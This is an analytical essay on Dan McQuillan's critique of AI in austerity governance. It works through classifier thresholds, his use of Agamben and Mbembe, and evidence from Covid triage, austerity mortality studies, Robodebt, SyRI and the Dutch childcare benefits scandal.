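# Dan McQuillan's argument that AI deepens austerity, exclusion and necropolitical violence

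## 2008 to 2020: public spending cuts, suspended rights and the first version of the argument

Dan McQuillan is a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, who criticises how governments use artificial intelligence. According to his Goldsmiths staff page, *Dr Dan McQuillan*, he has a doctorate in experimental particle physics and later held digital roles at Amnesty International and in Britain's National Health Service. He argues that governments which have cut public services use AI to ration what remains, that people lose rights in the process without a hearing, and that institutions end up treating some lives as disposable. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022), an article adapted from his book *Resisting AI*, describes AI as a layered arrangement of technologies, institutions and ideologies, so his argument concerns welfare offices and police forces as much as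 software. His criticism remains as strong in the abstract of a recent talk, *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum* (McQuillan, 2026), which calls AI "a fake solution to real crises".

In 2015 McQuillan was mainly worried about surveillance and civil liberties, and he put austerity at the centre of his argument only around 2019. Austerity here means cuts to public spending that governments make to reduce their deficits, especially the cuts that followed the 2008 financial crash. McQuillan (2019), in *Non-Fascist AI*, attributes the appeal of AI to the gap between "cash-strapped services and rising demand". If a computer can predict where trouble will arise, an agency can direct its remaining money there without anyone having to reconsider whether the cuts were justified.

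### How a classifier sorts people

By AI McQuillan means machine learning: a program fits a statistical model to past data and then uses the model to classify or predict new cases. McQuillan (2019), in *Towards an anti-fascist AI*, a talk he gave at Goldsmiths, explains it through the school exercise of drawing a straight line through scattered points. Given points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, one looks for the numbers a and b that make

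Σ (yᵢ − a − b·xᵢ)²

as small as possible. The sum adds up the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line, so the smallest sum gives the best-fitting line.

Machine learning does something similar with far more variables. A programmer turns each person into a list of numbers (age, months on benefit, changes of address), which sets that person's position in an abstract space. A formula called the loss function adds up how far the model's answers are from the known answers in past cases, and the computer adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the total. This produces a decision boundary, the line in that space between people the model puts in one class, such as "risk", and people it puts in another.

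For a new person, the model typically gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. The program can pick the class with the highest score, or the agency can set its own threshold and investigate everyone whose risk score exceeds, say, 0.7. In his 2020 essay *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI*, McQuillan points out that a neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) always produces a predicted class, however poor the correlations behind it. This is true of the software, but an agency can ignore weak scores, and its choice of threshold is a policy decision.

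The choice matters most when the thing predicted is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, and a model flags 90% of them but only 5% of the honest claimants. It flags 900 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people, so about 85% of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. This could be a nuisance or an injustice, depending on what happens to them once they are flagged. To address that, McQuillan turns from statistics to political theory.

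### Suspended law, bare life and necropolitics

In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception" (as translated in Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt*). He meant that supreme power in a state belongs to whoever can suspend its laws in an emergency. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben used this idea to analyse modern government in *State of Exception*. In a state of exception, the authorities suspend the law's protections in the name of necessity. Agamben's central case is the decree of 28 February 1933, which suspended the articles of the German constitution that protected individual liberties. Nobody revoked it, so legally the whole Third Reich was a twelve-year state of exception. The constitution survived on paper, but a second, informal structure of power existed beside it. Agamben thought that democracies were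 also turning emergency measures into an ordinary technique of government.

McQuillan borrows two ideas from this theory. The first is "force of law", a legal term for decrees that bind people as a statute would, although no parliament has passed them. Agamben argues that in a state of exception, valid laws have no effect, while acts that are not law still compel people. He calls this "a force of law without law". The second is bare life, or naked life in some translations, meaning a person stripped of legal and political standing. Agamben saw it in the detainees at Guantánamo Bay. Under the American president's military order of November 2001, they were neither prisoners of war nor accused of a crime, so they had no legal status that a lawyer could appeal to.

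Necropolitics is the exercise of power by deciding who may live and who must die or face exposure to death. The Cameroonian theorist Achille Mbembe introduced the term in a 2003 essay and used it as the title of a book that appeared in English in 2019 (Critical Legal Thinking, *Achille Mbembe*, 2020). The French philosopher Michel Foucault had already used the word "biopower" for power that manages life itself, including a population's health and birth rate. In *New Books*, an excerpt from the book, Mbembe (2020) asks whether biopower can account for politics whose first aim is to kill an enemy, under the name of war or the fight against terror. He thought that a concept built around managing life could not adequately explain regimes whose central project is destroying human bodies and populations. He regarded such regimes as part of normal modern politics, not as a form of insanity.

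His subject in that passage is killing. Critical Legal Thinking extends the concept to people whom governments expose to death indirectly, including through impoverishment and insecure work. Applying the term to a benefits office requires this wider definition, and also evidence that people are really being exposed to death, because stopping a payment is very different from carrying out a massacre.

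### The 2015 paper, step by step

McQuillan first made the argument in *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015), without drawing on Mbembe. He was writing shortly after Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies, and he thought the outcry put too little blame on business, since internet companies also tracked everyone to sell advertising.

McQuillan starts with databases. Older relational databases keep information in fixed tables, so their designers have to anticipate what people will ask. Newer "NoSQL" databases don't require fixed tables, so analysts can ask new questions of old data at any time. Information that people gave for one purpose can then be used to predict something else.

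The predictions rest on correlation. A program finds that people with certain traits have more often defaulted on loans or committed crimes, and it scores new people by how closely they resemble that group. It doesn't explain why the traits and the outcome go together, and some of the scores will be wrong. McQuillan adds that the basis for a score may be unclear to humans even when they have all the data, because the "reasoning" is a tangle of statistical patterns.

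McQuillan next discusses action taken in advance, using Ian Kerr and Jessica Earle's notion of preemptive prediction, which is prediction used deliberately to narrow another person's future options. His main example is the no-fly list, the US government's list of people who may not board an aircraft, which the Terrorist Screening Center compiles. The list penalises people without a prior offence, charge or hearing. They usually learn they are on it when they try to board, they meet legal obstruction when they ask why, and they can find out whether they have been removed only by turning up for another flight.

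The no-fly list illustrates punishment by suspicion well, but it is weaker evidence about algorithms than it looks, because McQuillan never says that a machine chooses the names. (An algorithm did produce his next example, the Chicago police "heat list" of people likely to be involved in a shooting.) Four years later, in a footnote to *Non-Fascist AI*, he was more careful, calling the no-fly list a "digitally mediated" state of exception and saying only that hidden algorithmic decisions could come to operate in a similar manner. The list is therefore an analogy that shows what a secret decision with no appeal is like for the person subject to it, but it does not show how often algorithms make such decisions.

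McQuillan draws his conclusion from the principle of due process, which requires that a judgement against someone rest on evidence and reasoning that person can see and contest. A correlation inside a model provides no such reasoning. If officials act on it anyway, their decision binds like a legal ruling without anything like a legal procedure behind it, which is Agamben's force of law without law. McQuillan's everyday example is a Facebook user whom the company's software shuts out for breaking the rules. The user gets no real explanation, has nobody to appeal to and loses years of contacts. When such exclusions spread across credit, insurance and public services, he writes, the effect will be "continuous partial states of exception". He does not define the phrase, but his examples suggest that the exclusions are continuous because the scores update in real time, and partial because a person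 loses one service or permission at a time rather than all the rights of citizenship at once.

McQuillan concedes a good deal by using the word "partial". Agamben's detainee has no legal status, whereas someone who fails a credit check can still vote, sue and call the police. McQuillan also grants that software for predicting which parolees will reoffend operates "within a legal context". His example of a full exception is the disposition matrix, the Obama administration's database for hunting terrorism suspects, which he links to the rise in drone strikes. But the US officials he quotes describe a continually updated file of biographies, locations and associates, which leaves unclear how much any algorithm decided.

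McQuillan's 2015 paper gives budget cuts half a sentence, in which he remarks that "crisis-driven cuts and outsourcing" have thinned governments' resources while big data offers them a wealth of information. He does not use the word "austerity". In his account, governments adopt these methods mostly because of Silicon Valley's example, in particular the publisher Tim O'Reilly's proposal for "algorithmic regulation", under which agencies would manage social problems with the kind of feedback loops that Google uses against spam. Near the end he repeats Agamben's warning that a permanent state of exception turns the legal system into a "killing machine", and recalls that the Nazis used IBM's punch-card tabulators. He does not explain how credit scoring would lead to such an outcome.

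### Why he thought the law could not help

McQuillan's most contestable claim in the paper is that appeals to privacy and data protection, the remedy most people would try first, may be useful as a tactic but are "futile as a strategy". He argues that predictive algorithms hide the act of inference, so nobody can meet due process's basic requirement that judgements be made in the open. More fundamentally, he argues that legal distinctions no longer work in a state of exception, including the distinction between public and private on which privacy law depends.

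The first reason holds for some models but not others. An official can read a simple points score line by line and tell a claimant which answer lost her the payment. This is much harder with a large neural network, but a court or parliament can still object to that opacity by forbidding the agency to rely on the model, or by demanding reasons that a person can state and defend.

The second reason comes close to assuming what it should prove. If algorithmic decisions create a space without law, then law is by definition no use there. But whether they create such a space is the point at issue, and the evidence is whether people who challenge these decisions can get a ruling that an agency obeys. Even the no-fly list fits the claim poorly. The legal obstruction may have been severe, but McQuillan's source for it is a report from the third day of a trial over why one Dr. Ibrahim had been barred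 from the United States, so the case did reach court.

McQuillan has set law aside, so he looks for resistance outside it. His examples are the hacker movement Anonymous and "cryptoparties", gatherings where people teach each other to encrypt their messages, but neither offers much help to someone whose benefits have stopped.

By 2019 McQuillan's complaint against the law had changed. In *Non-Fascist AI* he says that everyday algorithms will not create a state of emergency as such, and that the injustices they will amplify are "perfectly legal". He objects to anti-discrimination law because it imagines that society is already a level playing field. This argument relies much less on Agamben than the earlier one about suspended law, and it is stronger, because a government can cut a disability benefit openly and by statute, leave every right of appeal intact, and still make the claimant poorer.

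### Bureaucracy, welfare and austerity

*Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI* applies the argument to welfare administration. McQuillan describes AI as an upgrade of bureaucracy, which the sociologist Max Weber had defined as the means by which states impose rational control on complex societies. Bureaucracy's officials consider indifference a virtue and apply rules without letting their feelings interfere, so they welcome statistical models. McQuillan thinks even research on removing bias from data suits them, because it promises another formal audit after which work can continue as before.

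McQuillan sees a deeper similarity between bureaucracy and machine learning in "distance". Bureaucrats govern people they never meet, and a model learns by reducing the distance between its predictions and the data. This comparison relies rather heavily on a pun. The distance in a loss function measures error, and an agency could reduce it to zero and still be remote from the people it serves. The practical point holds without the pun, because a caseworker who sees a score instead of a person has less chance to notice that the score is wrong.

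McQuillan now treats austerity as the driving force. Every part of the state has to do more with less, he writes, and administrators and technologists combine their methods under cover of the crisis. The harm reaches welfare first. Ministers present an algorithm for benefit payments as a technical improvement that needs no democratic debate, and new conditions for claimants come in with it. He cites systems in several countries, including SyRI in the Netherlands and Robodebt in Australia. The claimant now appears "not as a rights holder but as a supplicant to an algorithm". This finally connects the cuts to the lost rights of the 2015 paper, because the same decision saves money and removes the claimant's chance to argue.

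McQuillan acknowledges that many current welfare algorithms are "clumsy codifications" of assumptions officials already held, and that machine learning is the next step. A system that applies fixed rules without learning from data is at most a precursor to it. The failures of such systems are good evidence of what cost-cutting governments do with automation, but weaker evidence about machine learning. They don't support his further claim that AI's core technical operations make it discriminate. Every classifier separates cases, but an agency could use the same mathematics to find families who are missing out on money and send it to them.

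His account of feedback is more persuasive, and it is testable. When a risk score helps send someone to prison, prison weakens their family ties and job prospects. This makes a further offence more likely and raises their next score. McQuillan attributes part of the growth of the American prison population, and of its racial disparities, to this loop, citing "many scholars" he does not name.

McQuillan then goes much further, warning that a welfare state that served only national economic success would eventually "optimize out" the "useless eaters", the Nazi phrase for disabled people whom the regime killed. He connects this to disabled people in Britain whom officials had reclassified as fit for work, and to suicide statistics. However, his footnote cites a 2012 paper by Ben Barr and colleagues that studied suicides associated with the 2008 to 2010 recession in England, not the fitness-for-work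 tests. The essay offers no other evidence for the most serious step in his argument, that withdrawing payments leads to deaths.

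## 2022: how Resisting AI moves from rationing services to letting people die

In *Resisting AI* (2022), McQuillan tries to explain how a stopped payment can lead to a death, which his earlier essays did not do. Chapter 3 deals mainly with what automated classification already does to people, and chapter 4 with what governments could do with it in a crisis.

McQuillan uses "AI Violence", the title of chapter 3, to mean the harm that people suffer through automated classification and the institutions that act on it, including harm by neglect. A year earlier, in the abstract of *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021), he had promised to follow a model's workings from the loss function to "administrative violence". As Steven George (2024) explains in a review of the book, McQuillan borrows from several theorists, including Gayatri Spivak and Hannah Arendt. He takes "epistemic violence", which means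 denying that people can know and speak about their own lives, from Spivak, and "thoughtlessness", the habit of officials who carry out cruel policies without considering what they are doing, from Arendt. Because "AI Violence" covers harms as different as a rejected form and a death, proving that AI causes the milder ones does not prove that it causes deaths.

### From budget cuts to disposable people

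McQuillan does not number his steps, but the argument has six.

1. After the 2008 crash, governments cut services while poverty and ill health raised the demand for them. This is history, and English social care bears it out. Real spending on adult social care fell by 1.19% a year between 2010 and 2014, after rising by 3.17% a year in the previous decade, according to Watkins, Wulaningsih and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of health and social care spending constraints on mortality in England*.
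2. Agencies use classifiers to ration what is left. Here McQuillan relies on how classifiers work, since a model can rank any number of people and an agency can put the decision boundary wherever its money runs out. He told Computer Weekly, in *AI interview*, that AI is a "mode of allocation" which finds "statistically refined ways to divide an ever smaller pie".
3. The people left out cannot see why, and this creates the partial states of exception of his 2015 paper. McQuillan argues by analogy, from the no-fly list again and now also from the refugee camps at Moria in Greece and Calais in France. Officials and police created the conditions in those camps without needing a classifier.
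4. Politicians and companies justify the exclusions through securitisation, presenting the excluded as a threat to survival. This is a forecast, and McQuillan stretches the concept to make it, because he includes threats to "the integrity of the platform". His example is Airbnb, which banned guests with excellent reviews for unexplained "security reasons". A company that turns away a guest is hardly telling the public that society is in mortal danger.
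5. Policing and prison-like control spread. Predictive policing systems such as ShotSpotter and PredPol give this step some history. The rest is analogy, since McQuillan also calls it "carceral" when software fences people off from services, as American lenders once did by refusing mortgages to whole districts.
6. In a severe enough crisis, governments treat some people as disposable. This is a forecast too. McQuillan expects racial supremacy and machine learning to combine in a new eugenics, and thinks climate change could bring on the crisis.

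The evidence for McQuillan's accusations weakens as they become more severe. The early steps in his argument are still worth taking seriously, and a small example shows how much of the harm comes from the software.

### An invented example: 10,000 job seekers

Imagine an employment office with 10,000 job seekers and 3,000 places on a scheme that offers training and a personal adviser. A model gives each person a score between 0 and 1 for how much the scheme would probably help, and the office admits everyone who scores at least t. If N(t) is the number of people with scores of t or more, and K is the number of places, the office picks the threshold at which

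N(t) = K.

Suppose there are 3,000 places, and people need a score of at least 0.62 to get one. The finance ministry then cuts the places to 2,000, and a technician raises the threshold to 0.71. The 1,000 people with scores from 0.62 to just under 0.71 lose their help. The law and the model are unchanged, and those people need help as much as they did the week before.

The ministry's budget determined how many people would lose out, and the model selected them. Whether any of them can see and contest their score depends on the office's rules.

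Now suppose that 2,500 of the 10,000 need the scheme. After the cut, even a perfect model would leave 500 of them without a place. If the actual model gives 1,400 of the 2,000 places to people who need them, 1,100 go without, 500 because of the cut and 600 because of the model's mistakes. A lottery would reach only about 500 of the 2,500. Appeals could correct some of the 600 mistakes, but they could not undo the cut, so everyone who won an appeal would take a place from somebody else.

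McQuillan is right that software makes this kind of cut easy to miss. A minister who abolished an entitlement by statute would have to defend the decision in public, while a change from 0.62 to 0.71 looks like maintenance. But he also writes that under austerity "AI becomes machinery for the reproduction of scarcity", and in the example the ministry produced the scarcity. This stronger claim requires that ministers cut deeper because they have the model, which could happen, since a cut that causes less fuss is more tempting. McQuillan cites the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who reported that digital reforms conceal changes to the social contract, but he offers no case in which a government cut more because it had a model.

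### Triage and do-not-resuscitate notices in the pandemic

For the last step, McQuillan relies mainly on the first months of Covid-19 in Britain. He writes that guidelines told doctors to consider patients with autism, mental disorders or learning disabilities "frail", which gave them lower priority for ventilators. He adds that some local doctors sent disabled people blanket do-not-resuscitate notices.

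McQuillan's account of the guidelines is only partly right. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes the health service's clinical guidance, recommended that staff use the Clinical Frailty Scale to help decide about intensive care. The scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill) and largely measures how much help a person needs. Someone who depends on others for all personal care scores 7, whether the cause is physical or cognitive, so a healthy young woman with a severe learning disability could get the same score as a very frail old woman.

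NICE had not fully specified when staff should use the scale, according to *Insights from Module 3 of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) by Irwin Mitchell, a law firm that supported the charity Mencap at the inquiry. Before the end of March 2020, NICE amended the guidance so that the scale no longer applied to younger people or anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism. Mencap's acting chief executive told the inquiry that by then the "genie was out of the bottle". NICE seems to have been careless rather than determined to put disabled people last, but the difference would have mattered little to a patient who did not get a ventilator that month.

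McQuillan does not mention the episode that best fits his argument, a scorecard that NHS England was preparing in March 2020 for use if hospitals were overwhelmed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published it, the *COVID-19 Decision Support Tool*, in 2024. It gave patients up to 6 points for age, plus their frailty score and further points for chronic illnesses. A total above 8 pointed to care on an ordinary ward instead of intensive care. An 82-year-old with well-controlled medical problems would get 6 points for age and 3 for frailty, for a total of at least 9.

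The draft left room for doctors' discretion, including when a stable condition distorted the frailty score. NHS England's medical director, Stephen Powis, told the inquiry he had been "personally terrified" that the health service would be overwhelmed, as Healthcare Management reported in *Draft document to prioritise patients during Covid revealed at inquiry*. The plan ended on 28 March 2020, when Powis concluded that hospitals would not run out of capacity. The scorecard was a table of fixed points that a doctor could add up by hand, so even in McQuillan's terms it would count at most as a precursor system.

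The evidence on do-not-resuscitate notices supports him better. A report by the care regulator, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), recorded concerns from the beginning of the pandemic that doctors were applying these notices to groups of people. Healthcare Management's *Trust adopted blanket do-not-resuscitate policy during Covid* reports testimony from a member of the Resuscitation Council UK's executive that at least one NHS trust had adopted a blanket policy. Several witnesses described families who learned of a notice only after the patient had died or gone home, according to the inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*. In those cases the decision was made in secret, with no chance of appeal, and took only a form and a signature. However, the Resuscitation Council had publicly opposed blanket notices, as did national guidance in April 2020. The doctors and managers responsible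 were breaking with official policy, which is different from a state suspending its own law.

Irwin Mitchell cites the inquiry's estimate that people with learning disabilities died at six times the general rate in spring 2020. From January to November, their death rate was 70% higher after adjustment for personal and household characteristics. Neither figure separates deaths that followed a refusal of treatment from deaths with other causes. The care-sector leader Vic Rayner complained in Care Talk that the inquiry had failed to connect frailty scoring and misused notices with the denial of treatment.

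None of this evidence involves AI. McQuillan reports that researchers built hundreds of AI tools to diagnose Covid-19 or predict who would become seriously ill, and that none of them made a real difference. He calls the pandemic's triage "figurative" of how algorithms will distribute people's chances in life, conceding that it is an analogy. The evidence does show that some British institutions, under pressure, ranked old and disabled people lower. A model trained on their decisions might well do the same, but McQuillan gives no example of this.

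To put rationing under rules, the inquiry recommends in *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* that the UK's governments publish a framework for allocating intensive care when no beds remain, with public consultation, stated triggers and clear legal duties for doctors. Some patients would still go without intensive care, but they or their families would know the rules and could ask whether doctors had followed them.

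### Where the figure of 120,000 deaths comes from

McQuillan adds the pandemic's victims to an estimated 120,000 excess deaths from the first years of austerity. He cites no study for that number in the article adapted from the book, but it matches the estimate by Watkins and colleagues.

They fitted a trend to England's death rates from 2001 to 2010, adjusted for age, and extended it to 2014. They then added up the gaps:

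excess deaths = Σ (observed deaths − expected deaths).

The gap was 8,148 deaths in 2012, 18,896 in 2013 and 18,324 in 2014, a total of 45,368 (95% confidence interval 34,530 to 56,206). The other 75,000 or so, more than 60% of the figure, come from a projection to 2017.

Watkins and colleagues also compared spending with deaths year by year. Each £10 fall in real social care spending per head was associated with about five more care home deaths per 100,000 people. The analysis had only 28 data points, one for each sex in each of 14 years. They acknowledge that they probably found an association rather than a cause, and that they cannot tell how many of the deaths were preventable.

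Critics responded quickly. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on health and social care spending*, Martin Roland, a health services researcher at Cambridge, accepted that mortality had stopped falling but called the link to spending speculative. Two analysts at the Health Foundation, a British health charity, pointed out that death rates in Germany and Austria were also higher in 2013 than in 2011, although neither country had made comparable cuts. They added that the earlier trend, if it continued, would bring mortality to zero by about 2050. A straight-line projection would do that, but the type of model Watkins and colleagues used normally projects a constant percentage fall, which never reaches zero. Even so, the analysts' broader point is right, because nobody can assume that death rates would have kept falling at the old pace.

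Later research makes it more likely that austerity caused deaths, but doesn't settle how many. In *Is Austerity Responsible for the Stalled Mortality Trends Across Many High-Income Countries?*, Broadbent, Walsh and colleagues (2024) screened 5,720 studies and found seven that met their criteria. Six found harm and one found no effect, but the certainty of the evidence was low. For cuts on the scale that Britain began in 2010, they give two estimates of additional deaths per year, about 74,000 and 115,000. The interval around the lower estimate includes zero. *Long-term negative divergence in mortality at ages 25–49 years* reports that British adults in this age group were already falling behind their peers abroad in 1990, well before these cuts, though it suggests austerity may have made the problem worse.

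*Social security cuts and life expectancy* is the most useful study for McQuillan's argument because it concerns cuts to benefits. The researchers compared local authorities in England, Scotland and Wales and estimated a loss of about one month of life expectancy for every £100 cut per head of the working-age population. The evidence is still observational, and again the study did not examine classifiers.

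Watkins and colleagues found that the excess deaths were confined to people aged 60 and over and did not correlate with deprivation across local areas. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the state sorted the population into the worthy and the disposable. McQuillan also criticises AI because the Victorian eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed regression and correlation. But Watkins and colleagues used regression to estimate the deaths he blames on the government, so we can learn little about how people use the method from its origins.

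### Making live and letting die

McQuillan describes necropolitics as the operation of "making live/letting die" and credits Mbembe, but the phrase comes from Foucault. In a lecture in Paris in March 1976, Foucault contrasted the old sovereign's right to take life or let live with a newer power to make live and let die. A modern state keeps people alive through sanitation, insurance and medicine, which it can also withhold. Foucault argued that racism lets such a state decide who must die, and he counted exposing people to a greater risk of death as indirect killing.

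Mbembe's own examples of necropolitics include the slave plantation and the colony, where rulers kill openly or keep whole populations in conditions so terrible that he calls the people there the living dead.

Foucault's phrase fits the evidence on austerity much better than Mbembe's examples. Ministers who cut social care and accept that some old people will die sooner are letting people die. Even this charge requires evidence of what the ministers knew, which a count of excess deaths cannot provide. McQuillan nevertheless goes on to discuss the camp, whose historical logic he says includes "a program of elimination", and warns that algorithms will produce a "virtual camp". Neither the pandemic evidence nor the mortality studies show anything of that kind.

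McQuillan connects rationing services to letting people die by writing that "the most fundamental decision boundary" separates those who can live from those who must be allowed to die. The phrase is a metaphor, since a real decision boundary separates whatever classes the programmer has specified.

### What the reviewers objected to

Milan Stürmer and Mark Carrigan praised McQuillan's explanation of machine learning in the LSE Review of Books but found the link between AI and fascism "more tenuous". They thought he mostly repeats twentieth-century criticisms of bureaucracy and neglects what is specific to the technology. They were more interested in his remark that fascism "will claim to solve" the social contradictions that AI amplifies, but thought he had left the idea undeveloped. On this reading, AI worsens a crisis and fascists then benefit from it, whatever software they use themselves.

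McQuillan had anticipated part of this in the introduction to *Resisting AI*. He denies that AI is fascist or that it has any deterministic link to fascism. He argues that fascists need a deep social crisis and have come to power when existing elites decided to use them. AI contributes by making certain responses to a crisis seem normal, so it "lends itself to 'fascization'". The Computer Weekly interview quotes an earlier conversation in which he likewise said that he was not calling AI fascist, but that it "lends itself to those kinds of solutions".

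Stürmer and Carrigan were asking what AI adds to ordinary bureaucracy. The phrase "lends itself to" does little to answer this, because card indexes and censuses lend themselves to persecution too. It would answer a critic who accused McQuillan of calling software fascist.

Nathan Schneider of the University of Colorado Boulder made a related objection in his review. He thinks McQuillan is right to direct attention to policing, borders and credit scores, but he sees the real enemy there as the older power structures that now use the technology. McQuillan would accept most of this. In the interview he calls his approach "radical continuity" and describes AI as the latest product of a society that already runs from the top down.

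Florencio Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024) admired the book but objected to its dismissal of data protection law. He pointed out that Meta had held back its Threads platform from the European Union, largely, he believed, because it feared lawsuits by the campaign group noyb. McQuillan answers in the interview that he expects future governments to be "more fascistic" and so does not trust them to regulate AI. That is a reason to worry about who will write future rules, but it does not show that existing rules fail.

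His most general defence is his definition of AI. In the introduction he calls it an "apparatus" of technology, institutions and ideology, which makes Schneider's structures of power part of what he is criticising. There is a good case for studying all three together. Reboot's *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan* welcomes a single theory of harm because listing bias, opacity and other faults separately can make each look fixable on its own. Even an unbiased model, for example, could have removed 1,000 people from the job scheme.

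The definition becomes a problem when McQuillan claims that AI *causes* the harm, because it could make the claim impossible to disprove. If the welfare office is part of AI, every cruelty the office commits counts against AI, including those it committed with paper files. Good results may not count in AI's favour. Schneider notes that McQuillan is reluctant to call the technology he would like to see "AI", because its design and purpose would have to be so different.

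But McQuillan also writes that AI will "amplify" existing inequalities. This claim can be tested by comparing a welfare office before and after it installs a classifier, with the same budget and rights of appeal. The classifier has made things worse if the office wrongly refuses more people afterwards or can no longer tell them why. If the office makes the same mistakes at the same rate and explains them just as well, the blame belongs to the people who set the budget and wrote the rules.

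## The cases he cites and what later inquiries found, 2013 to 2026

Courts, auditors and official inquiries have examined several of McQuillan's cases. Their findings usually show whether an agency used machine learning or fixed rules, whether it was trying to save money, whom it harmed and what made it stop. None of the cases offers a clean comparison of an office before and after it installed a classifier.

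### Robodebt and the division by 26

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme through which Australia's Department of Human Services reclaimed benefits from people it accused of under-reporting their earnings. Moynihan's *Robodebt* traces the scheme to 2013, when Tony Abbott's conservative government took office with a pledge to cut spending by recovering fraudulent or overpaid benefits. The cabinet approved the scheme as part of the 2015–16 budget.

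The method was simple arithmetic. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's figures generally covered a whole year. The department divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₆) / 26.

Averaging works for someone with steady wages, but not for a woman who earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she is entitled to the full A$500 while claiming because she earns nothing in those months. Her annual income of A$20,800, divided by 26, comes to A$800 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$150. The calculation therefore produces an overpayment of A$350 for each of 13 fortnights,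 a debt of A$4,550 that she does not owe.

She then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier, since the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11. The scheme did not use machine learning, but automation increased its scale. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the automated system could send out roughly that many letters in a week. McQuillan's account of austerity lacks a case in which a government pursued more money because it had the software, and Robodebt comes close to being one.

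The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, wrote of the "unreality" of the projected savings. Her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how far officials went to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings", and the dishonesty and collusion that hid the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words the prime minister quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

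Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some victims went without food and some died by suicide. Robodebt supports the claim that an administrative decision about benefits can contribute to deaths much better than McQuillan's earlier footnote on recession suicides does, but it is still far from a case of a state choosing whom to let die.

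The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but ran for another three years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions, began ruling against averaged debts in 2017. The department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and helped only the individuals concerned. In November 2019, while claimant Deanna Amato's test case was before the Federal Court, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. It conceded the case and in 2020 promised refunds.

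In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The payments will be tax-free and should arrive before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The company that funded the class action has gone to the appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

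The people who ran the scheme have faced little punishment. A government taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It cleared four and found serious corrupt conduct by two. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one had misled officials preparing the cabinet submission in 2015 and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

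### SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for finding people likely to be committing benefits or housing fraud. McQuillan describes it as combining many government databases and looking for people who resembled past fraudsters. Unusually high water use, for example, might suggest that someone claiming as a single person was living with a partner. Agencies applied SyRI only in particular poor neighbourhoods.

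It is uncertain whether SyRI used machine learning, because the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators. The state denied that the system was self-learning, and the District Court of The Hague said it could not check. In February 2020 the court ruled that the law authorising SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The system was too opaque for anyone to verify, and people did not learn that it had processed their data. The court was judging a law, so it did not count individual victims. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

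This ruling counts against McQuillan's 2015 claim that appeals to privacy are futile as a strategy. The claimants in The Hague won on privacy grounds, and the system's opacity, which he expected to defeat such appeals, helped them. But in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law that opponents call "Super SyRI", which lets partnerships of public and private bodies pool data to fight crime.

McQuillan also cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the *toeslagenaffaire*. In *Public policymaking*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, he says officials could have prevented both this scandal and Robodebt by listening to the people affected. The tax authority accused parents of fraud and demanded that they repay years of childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Heikkila writes in Politico that there were tens of thousands of victims and that one mother spent nine years caught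 up in the affair.

In this case, the tax authority did use machine learning, in the form of a self-learning model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. For years, its inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the high-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored highly. Tech Policy Press' *How algorithmic systems automate inequality* notes that the government had presented the scoring as an objective replacement for human judgement.

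The size of the bills came from how officials interpreted the law, not from the model. A parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the entire benefit, so a small gap in the paperwork could produce an enormous debt. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from a normal repayment plan. Investigators picked out some families without any score, by targeting everyone who used a particular childcare agency. Savings also mattered, because the tax authority expected its anti-fraud work to pay for itself.

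A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority for its discriminatory use of nationality. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still paying compensation.

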